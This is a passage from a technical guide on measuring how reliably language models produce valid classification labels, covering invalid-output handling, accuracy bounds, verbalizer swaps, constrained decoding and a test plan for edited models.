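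Invalid answers often come from harder items. Two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies in Epstein's benchmark failed to parse because the model gave one answer and then corrected it with another. A model seems more likely to do this when a question is difficult, so leaving out such replies probably makes the test slightly easier. Epstein gave no score to Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned 67 empty replies out of 284, because the remaining questions would have been a biased selection. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as with Llama-3 70B on MATH, where most of the unparsed answers were correct.

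Dropping invalid outputs can mislead even if the dropped items are no harder than others of their class. Suppose a test has 900 routine messages and 100 emergencies, and a model would label 95% of the routine messages and 50% of the emergencies correctly. Its accuracy would be 90.5%. Now suppose 60 of the emergencies produce refusals, and the model gets half of the other 40 right. Accuracy on the valid outputs rises to 93.1%, because fewer emergencies are scored. Recall for emergencies stays at 50% among the valid outputs, but the model has correctly labelled only 20 of the 100.

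Zhou and Li's test had only 26 emergencies, so the choice of rule could have mattered despite the low failure rate. A failure rate of 2.7% is eight messages, enough to remove almost a third of the emergencies. But none can have been removed for the best configurations of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their published recall for emergencies, 0.423 and 0.577, equals 11/26 and 15/26, and no slightly smaller denominator gives either figure. Both models therefore gave a valid label for every emergency, and their few failures were on other messages.

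An evaluator can run the same check by calculating the valid label rate for each correct label, and for easy and hard items if the test marks them. Similar rates make dropping invalid outputs less risky but don't prove it is safe, since the items with invalid outputs could still be harder than the others in their group.

### Bounds on the missing accuracy

Without any assumption about the invalid items, we can still put limits on the accuracy the model would have had if every answer had been readable. The unknown $a_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives

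$$v\,a_v \;\le\; a \;\le\; v\,a_v + (1-v)$$

With a valid label rate of 80% and a valid-only accuracy of 75%, the lower limit is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ and the upper limit is $60\% + 20\% = 80\%$. The lower limit is strict accuracy, and the width of the range is the share of invalid outputs. The upper limit is also the score if a perfect reviewer handles every invalid output.

For the two invented models at the start of this section, the range is 69.3% to 70.3% for A and 64% to 84% for B. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results which model would have been more accurate if every answer had been readable.

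Assumptions can narrow the range. If the model would have done no better on the missing items than on the others, the upper limit falls to valid-only accuracy, which is 75% in the first example. If it would also have done at least as well as random guessing among four labels, the lower limit rises to $60\% + 20\% \times 0.25 = 65\%$. The second assumption can fail, because a model that consistently misunderstands the task may do worse than chance. None of these limits accounts for sampling error or for answers that the parser accepted by mistake.

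*Hearsay or Fact?* applies the same idea to other measures. It replaces each missing value with the one least favourable to its conclusion, recomputes the confidence interval, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. This test is harder to pass when more answers are missing.

With many invalid answers, the limits are too wide to be of use. In the test where Dwivedi and Soni's parser failed on 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, they would be 76 points apart. A second parser left only 2% unparsed, and macro-F1 rose from 0.256 to 0.785, so most of the unread answers must have been correct. (The paper's explanation for the original failures is doubtful. It says that the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but the published code searches the whole reply for a label.)

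Better parsing can't always recover the missing labels. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of figures in Norwegian law that change over time, examined random samples of 30 unreadable answers from several models. For NB-Llama 8B, nine of the 30 contained a single clear value in a format the scoring program didn't accept, and a more tolerant parser recovered 113 of the model's 604 unreadable answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 827 unreadable answers, all 30 sampled answers were refusals, with no figure for a parser to find. The upper limit is the score the model would have received if it had correctly answered every question it refused.

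## What can a valid label rate not show, and which tests fill the gap?

A model that ignores the items can still give valid labels 100% of the time, and so can one whose software blocks any other output. The valid label rate also can't show whether the model is following the instruction or acting out of habit, or whether a rise in accuracy comes from better judgement or better formatting. Other tests can distinguish these cases, and most of them reuse the same items with a changed prompt or a different way of reading the answer.

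### A model that always gives the same label

Suppose four models each label 100 film reviews, 60 of them positive and 40 negative, and every answer is valid. The first four columns of numbers show each model's confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class received each label.

| Model | Positive, labelled positive | Positive, labelled negative | Negative, labelled positive | Negative, labelled negative | Share labelled positive | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
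|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 58% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Constant | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Random | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 6 | 54 | 36 | 4 | 42% | 10% | 0.10 |

The constant model writes "positive" every time, so its accuracy equals the share of positive reviews. On a test with 95 positive reviews out of 100, it would score 95%. Macro-F1 reveals this failure because the model's F1 for "negative" is zero.

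The label distribution (the share of answers that give each label) also shows when a model always gives the same label. It can be used even in tasks that have no correct labels, such as Shan and Mueller's labeling of professions, where a model that called every profession Male would get the worst possible bias score.

The random model writes "positive" exactly as often as it should, so detecting it takes the confusion matrix rather than the label distribution. The reversed model separates good reviews from bad ones as well as the good model does, but it swaps the labels. Its low accuracy score alone could be mistaken for an inability to tell the reviews apart.

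A model that always gives the same label may be favoring the label's position rather than the word itself. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier example in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to the letter A under both orderings of the same list. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the prompt with the labels in a different order.

### Does the label come from the instruction or from habit?

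"Positive" and "negative" are the obvious words for the sentiment of a review, so a model might write them regardless of the instruction. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, tested this by changing the verbalizer, the mapping from each class to the word the model had to write.

| Kind of label | For a positive review, write | For a negative review, write |
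|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Unnatural | negative | positive |

A model that ignores the neutral mapping and writes "positive" has used a label outside the allowed set, so its valid label rate falls. If it ignores the unnatural mapping, it still writes an allowed label, so the rate stays at 100% and only its accuracy shows that it didn't follow the instruction.

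Li and colleagues used nine two-class datasets, with 100 examples for every mapping. They also used pairs such as 1 and 0 or yes and no, in the usual order and reversed. GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones, but its accuracy was 15.7 points lower with unnatural labels, and ChatGPT's was 11.8 points lower. Two older model families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, scored well below 50% with unnatural labels, which suggests they often kept to the usual meanings.

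The hardest version swapped the datasets' own label names. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then did about as well as random guessing on average, although they could still do very well on some tasks, such as sentiment. The models are from early 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the method works on any classification test.

A simple formula helps to interpret the result. If a model has accuracy $a$ with natural labels and applies the swap on a share $s$ of the items, then with two classes

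$$\text{accuracy with swapped labels} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-a)$$

A model with 90% accuracy on natural labels scores 90% if it always applies the swap and 10% if it never does. A score of 50% could mean that it applies the swap half the time or that it has started to guess.

*ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing models that handle images and text, uses a measure called the match ratio, which depends less on accuracy. It is the share of items on which the model's answer under the new labels correctly translates its original answer. A model that wrongly calls a good film "negative", and then writes "positive" when the labels are swapped, has followed the instruction even though it misjudged the film. *ChEF* also shifts multiple-choice letters by one place, so the model must write D for A, A for B and so on. With four letters, guessing produces a match 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two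 labels.

### Swapped labels after further training

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied verbalizer manipulation to models before and after further training. They trained several versions of two Llama chat models, most on images and some on text alone. In the Llama 2 versions, scores fell for natural, neutral and unnatural labels after every kind of training except one, which used text and included instructions about the output format. They fell markedly after training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used image dataset that contains no explicit format instructions.

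The scoring rule makes this decline hard to interpret. Shiono and colleagues measured how many words the answer shared with the correct label and penalised extra words. Under this rule, "positive" scores 1 and "The movie review is positive." scores 0.4. A model that had become wordier would lose points with all three kinds of label, even if it followed every mapping. A larger fall with unnatural labels than with natural ones, scored with a parser that accepts extra words, would be stronger evidence of habit.

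### Labels copied from examples

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a test that swaps the labels in the worked examples but leaves the instruction unchanged. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a review, but its eight examples labeled favorable reviews negative and unfavorable ones positive. On one film-review dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the examples for 52.6% of the items and gave the usual label for the other 47.4%.

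Krishna Kumar concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot redefine labels, because no prediction was both correct and consistent with the swapped examples. But no prediction could be both, because the swapped label always differs from the correct one. The written instruction also still asked for the real sentiment, so a model that ignored the examples was following the instruction.

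Two other papers contradict the general conclusion. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned swapped labels from examples on tasks that depend on understanding the prompt text. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model also learned swapped sentiment labels, but it needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

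A model can also produce valid labels by copying them from the examples in its prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested four models with examples that used nonsense labels, and the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels. Leaving a sensible label out of the examples made it 1.6 to 9.4 times less likely than when the examples were balanced. A high valid label rate from a prompt with examples therefore doesn't show that the model can follow the instruction alone, so the evaluator should also run the prompt without examples.

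A word's usual meaning can interfere with a new definition even when the model gives the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest" in a document and asked for a related word. In one such test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct made "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". When a neutral word, "class", had the same new definition, the ratio was about 19 million. The neutral word is a control that separates the effect of the old meaning from the general difficulty of using a new definition. Wang found interference on average in all 11 model settings.

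### Multiple-choice questions with blank options

Lim and Lim removed the text of the options from multiple-choice questions, leaving the question, the labels "A." to "D." and the instruction to respond with only a label. A model that follows the format then has no basis for choosing between the labels, so it should be right 25% of the time on MMLU, which has four options.

Strict accuracy is the valid label rate multiplied by valid-only accuracy. If the valid answers are no better than guesses, valid-only accuracy is about 25%, so dividing the observed accuracy by 25% gives an estimate of the valid label rate. Averages for 17 models are below.

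| Labels | Accuracy with blank options | Estimated valid label rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 23.3% | 93% |
| Letters | 13.9% | 56% |
| Roman numerals | 13.0% | 52% |

On MMLU-Pro, guessing among ten options gives about 10% accuracy. Models averaged 4.9% when the options had letters but no content, which implies a valid label rate of 49%. With the options filled in, a slightly larger group of models gave valid letters 51% of the time. The similar rates suggest that difficulty with the options' content wasn't the main reason for the invalid letters.

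Lim and Lim conclude that the models can't follow a simple instruction. But some of the failures may have been sensible responses to a broken question. A model could point out that the options are missing, or answer directly with "Bladder", and the exact-match rule would mark both as wrong. The averages don't show how often this happened.

A score of 25% isn't proof of success, since a model that wrote "A" every time would get about the same. Reporting the valid label rate and the label distribution directly is better than inferring them from accuracy. The test is still useful for an edited model, because the edit can't lower the score by making the model worse at judging the options.

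### How constrained decoding guarantees a valid label

Constrained decoding makes invalid labels impossible. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed label, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write it, with $x$ for the prompt, $s_{<t}$ for the tokens so far and $V_C$ for the allowed next tokens,

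$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Some software penalizes disallowed tokens instead of banning them outright. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a penalty, which becomes a complete ban only when it is infinite.

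When software blocks every invalid label, the valid label rate is 100% whatever the model does, so it doesn't measure whether the model follows the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks that required structured output. Without constrained decoding, between 78.6% and 92.9% of a model's outputs had the right structure (11 to 13 of the 14 tasks). With it, every model reached 100%. Content errors remained, for example in tasks that needed several function calls in sequence.

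Scoring each label's probability, the method that the first section called rank classification, also always returns an allowed label, but it works differently. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, give the usual rule, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the label set:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x)$$

Constrained decoding commits to one token at a time, while this rule compares complete labels. The two can disagree when a label has several tokens. Suppose the allowed labels are "very positive", "very negative" and "neutral", and the model gives these probabilities:

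| Position | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First token | The | 0.5 |
| | very | 0.3 |
| | neutral | 0.2 |
| After "very" | good | 0.5 |
| | positive | 0.3 |
| | negative | 0.2 |

The same model can give three different answers to the same prompt, depending on the method used. If the software always picks the most probable token, a free answer starts with "The". Constrained decoding bans "The", picks "very", bans "good" and ends with "very positive". Probability scoring selects "neutral", because its probability is 0.2, while the complete label "very positive" has a probability of only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$.

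Scaling up the probabilities of the allowed tokens also makes the model look more confident than it is. In this example, the mask doubles the probability of "very" from 0.3 to 0.6. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating the finished answer's probabilities in a separate run without the mask.

### When the model was about to write something else

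Probability scoring can return a label even when the model gives almost no probability to any valid label. Guo and colleagues showed models a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked them to predict how many of 100 readers of the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The scoring program still compared the five numbers and produced a forecast.

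Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader got right from questions it got wrong, scoring 0.49 where chance is 0.5. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62.

Guo and colleagues check option mass, the total probability of the allowed options' first tokens, counting a shared token once. Computing it doesn't require the correct answers. For the three sentiment labels in the example, the option mass is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Option mass overstates the chance of a valid answer, because the model could begin with "very" and continue with "good", which is not an allowed label. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign.

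A low option mass doesn't always make the scores worthless. The researchers also asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true or false. "True" and "False" had a combined median probability of at most 0.00000005, but comparing the two still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a score of 0.86. The evaluator has to check the scores against correct labels to find out whether they are useful.

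### Comparing the three kinds of answer

Running free answers, constrained answers and probability scoring on the same items helps to locate the damage after an edit.

| Free answers | Constrained answers | Probability scoring | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The model still favours the right label but doesn't write it as asked |
| Validity falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | The mask forces a poor choice of token early in the label |
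| Validity falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The edit harmed both the format and the choice of label |
| Validity holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The edit harmed the choice of label |

These explanations are only likely, because the mask itself can change the answer. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it makes answers better or worse.

### Do constraints change accuracy?

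Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't lower accuracy. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must allow the correct answer $Y^*$. Then, if the software samples answers at random from the model's probabilities,

$$\text{accuracy with mask} = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t^*} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x)$$

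where $Z_t^*$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to the correct answer. For example, if the correct one-token label has a probability of 0.3 and all allowed labels together have 0.5, the mask raises expected accuracy from 30% to 60%.

In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of four names. Six Qwen models gained between 2.8 and 5.8 points when a mask restricted the final answer to exactly four letters. Part of the gain comes from the mask ruling out answers of the wrong length. A mask for a fixed label set helps in the same way.

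Constrained decoding can be especially useful when random sampling makes the output unstable. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B on a function-calling test fell from 63.9% to 22.3% when tokens were sampled at random instead of chosen as the most probable. Constrained decoding kept accuracy close to its original level.

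*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on science, math and logic questions, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the mask. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant change, 36 already showed one without the mask.

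Most of the newer closed models tested lost little or no accuracy, but GPT-5.4-nano was an exception. Averaged over tasks and formats, it scored 2.5 points above its free-form accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and 15.9 points below it when a mask also enforced the format. With the mask, its math accuracy fell by 59.4 points in XML but rose slightly in JSON. An evaluator can't assume that a mask is harmless because it was harmless for another model or format.

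The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both attribute most of the loss to the prompt. They also score free answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so the mask raises the score by making that answer usable. Lee and colleagues recover such answers with a fallback parser or a judge model, so the mask can improve the score less and any distortion is easier to see. The theorem doesn't cover Lee and colleagues' kind of scoring. If a model would have written "The reviewer loved it, so positive", banning "The" could force it to choose a label too early.

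Two further results suggest that masks do the most harm when a model can't work through the problem before answering. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that limiting output to a finite set of answers, without reasoning, reduces what a model can compute. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) links the distortion to the model giving little probability to the allowed continuations. Letting a 1-billion-parameter model write a free draft before the constrained answer raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a school math test, from 15.2% to 39.0%.

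Distortion from the mask is a particular problem for damaged models. An edit that lowers the valid label rate has probably also lowered the option mass, so the mask alters the model's output more. If constrained accuracy falls after such an edit, the model may have lost the ability to choose the right label, or the mask may be distorting its choice. Probability scoring helps distinguish between these explanations.

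### When better accuracy is only better formatting

Adding worked examples to a prompt often raises accuracy. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of that gain came from better formatting. They classified each answer as valid, an out-of-set label or an unrecognised variant, then compared each item's answers with and without the examples.

The decomposition has three parts, where $N$ is the number of items, OOS is an out-of-set label and VAR is an unrecognised variant:

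$$\text{label space} = \frac{n_{\text{right}}^{\text{OOS}\to\text{valid}} - n_{\text{right}}^{\text{valid}\to\text{OOS}}}{N}$$

$$\text{label format} = \frac{n_{\text{right}}^{\text{VAR}\to\text{valid}} - n_{\text{right}}^{\text{valid}\to\text{VAR}}}{N}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n^{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - n^{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

Each $n_{\text{right}}$ counts only the items whose answer changed between valid and invalid and whose valid answer had the correct label. Discrimination covers only items with a valid answer both times. The three parts add up to the change in strict accuracy.

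Suppose a model labels 100 items, first without examples in the prompt and then with them:

| Change in the answer | Items | Correct before | Correct after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-set to valid | 20 | 0 | 15 | Label space, +15 |
| Valid to out-of-set | 2 | 1 | 0 | Label space, -1 |
| Unrecognised variant to valid | 14 | 0 | 11 | Label format, +11 |
| Valid both times | 58 | 44 | 45 | Discrimination, +1 |
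| Invalid both times | 6 | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** | **71** | **+26** |

The valid label rate rose from 60% to 92%, while accuracy among valid answers hardly changed, from 75% to 77%. Overall accuracy rose by 26 points, of which 14 came from label space, 11 from label format and only one from discrimination. Among the 58 items with valid answers both times, six went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

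Long and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5 on nine classification datasets, with five examples per prompt. Label space and label format improved for every model and task, and together accounted for much of the gain. Discrimination was unstable, and on every dataset it got worse for at least one model. When the examples had incorrect labels, discrimination got worse but the valid share barely changed.

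A detailed instruction that listed the labels worked about as well as examples. With that instruction alone, both GPT-3.5 versions gave valid labels 100% of the time, and adding examples then did little for accuracy. Many current models already follow simple label instructions, so examples may improve their formatting less. However, choosing examples that resembled the test item raised discrimination, so the content of examples can also help.

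Two years before Long and colleagues, Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. They chose each answer by comparing the probabilities of the allowed labels, so their models could never give an invalid answer. The decomposition by Long and colleagues also counts how often freely generated answers were unusable.

The decomposition probably overstates how much of the gain comes from formatting. If an answer changes from an out-of-set label to a correct one, the formula attributes the whole gain to label space, even if the examples also helped the model judge the item. Running the prompt without examples, with decoding constrained to the valid labels, would show whether the model could already choose the right label.

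Formatting can still account for almost all of a gain in a newer model. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, counting only correct answers that a program could use, rose from 0% to 95.2% after the prompt was optimised. GPT-4o could presumably solve most of these school maths problems before the change.

The same formulas work for an edited model, with the original model as "before" and the edited one as "after". Negative values then measure the accuracy lost to each of three causes: out-of-set labels, unrecognised variants and worse choices between labels. Outputs without any label, such as blanks and repetition, need a fourth category.

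### A test plan for a changed model

To find out whether an edit harmed a model's grip on a label format, the evaluator can combine these tests as follows.

1. **Run the unchanged model.** Use the same software and settings as for the edited one. If the edit works through a sparse autoencoder, also run the model with the autoencoder in place and nothing switched off, because the reconstruction alone can change the output.
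2. **Make random edits of the same kind and size.** If the real edit switches off 100 features in each layer, switch off 100 random ones, and match how strongly the two edits change the model's activations. Repeat this at least 19 times. If the real edit were no different from the random ones, it would do the most damage of all 20 only one time in 20.
3. **Give every version the same items.** Keep the prompts, token limit and parser fixed. Include versions with neutral labels, swapped labels and a different label order. Record the confusion matrix and label distribution for each.
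4. **Collect free answers first, then constrained ones.** Save the raw text, and record probability scores and option mass for the same prompts. Report the valid label rate from the free answers only.
5. **Measure held-out perplexity.** Use the same human-written texts for every version. Also ask for some ordinary prose.
6. **Compare the versions item by item.** Calculate a confidence interval for the change in each score, not just for the score before and after.

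For the prose in step 5, judges should see the old and new versions side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told chat models to avoid commas or common words. The models usually obeyed, but their answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. A judge model found an average quality drop of only 3.5% when it scored each answer alone, while side-by-side comparison of the same model's answers showed a 23% drop.

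For the valid label rate in step 6, let $b$ be the number of items with a valid label only before the edit, $c$ the number with one only after it, and $n$ the number of items. The change and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 388 of 400 answers are valid before the edit and 368 after it, with 26 items losing a valid label and six gaining one. The rate falls 5 points, from 97% to 92%, with an interval of 2.3 to 7.7 points for the fall. Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which also compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If each prompt asks for several labels, the evaluator should instead resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's old and new answers together. The same method works for held-out perplexity, with whole texts in place of prompts.

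The random edits show how much of the fall is specific to the real edit. If they lower the valid label rate by 4 points on average, any edit of that size would cause most of the 5-point fall. If they lower it by 0.5 points on average and none lowers it by more than 2, the real edit probably removed something the model needs to follow the format.
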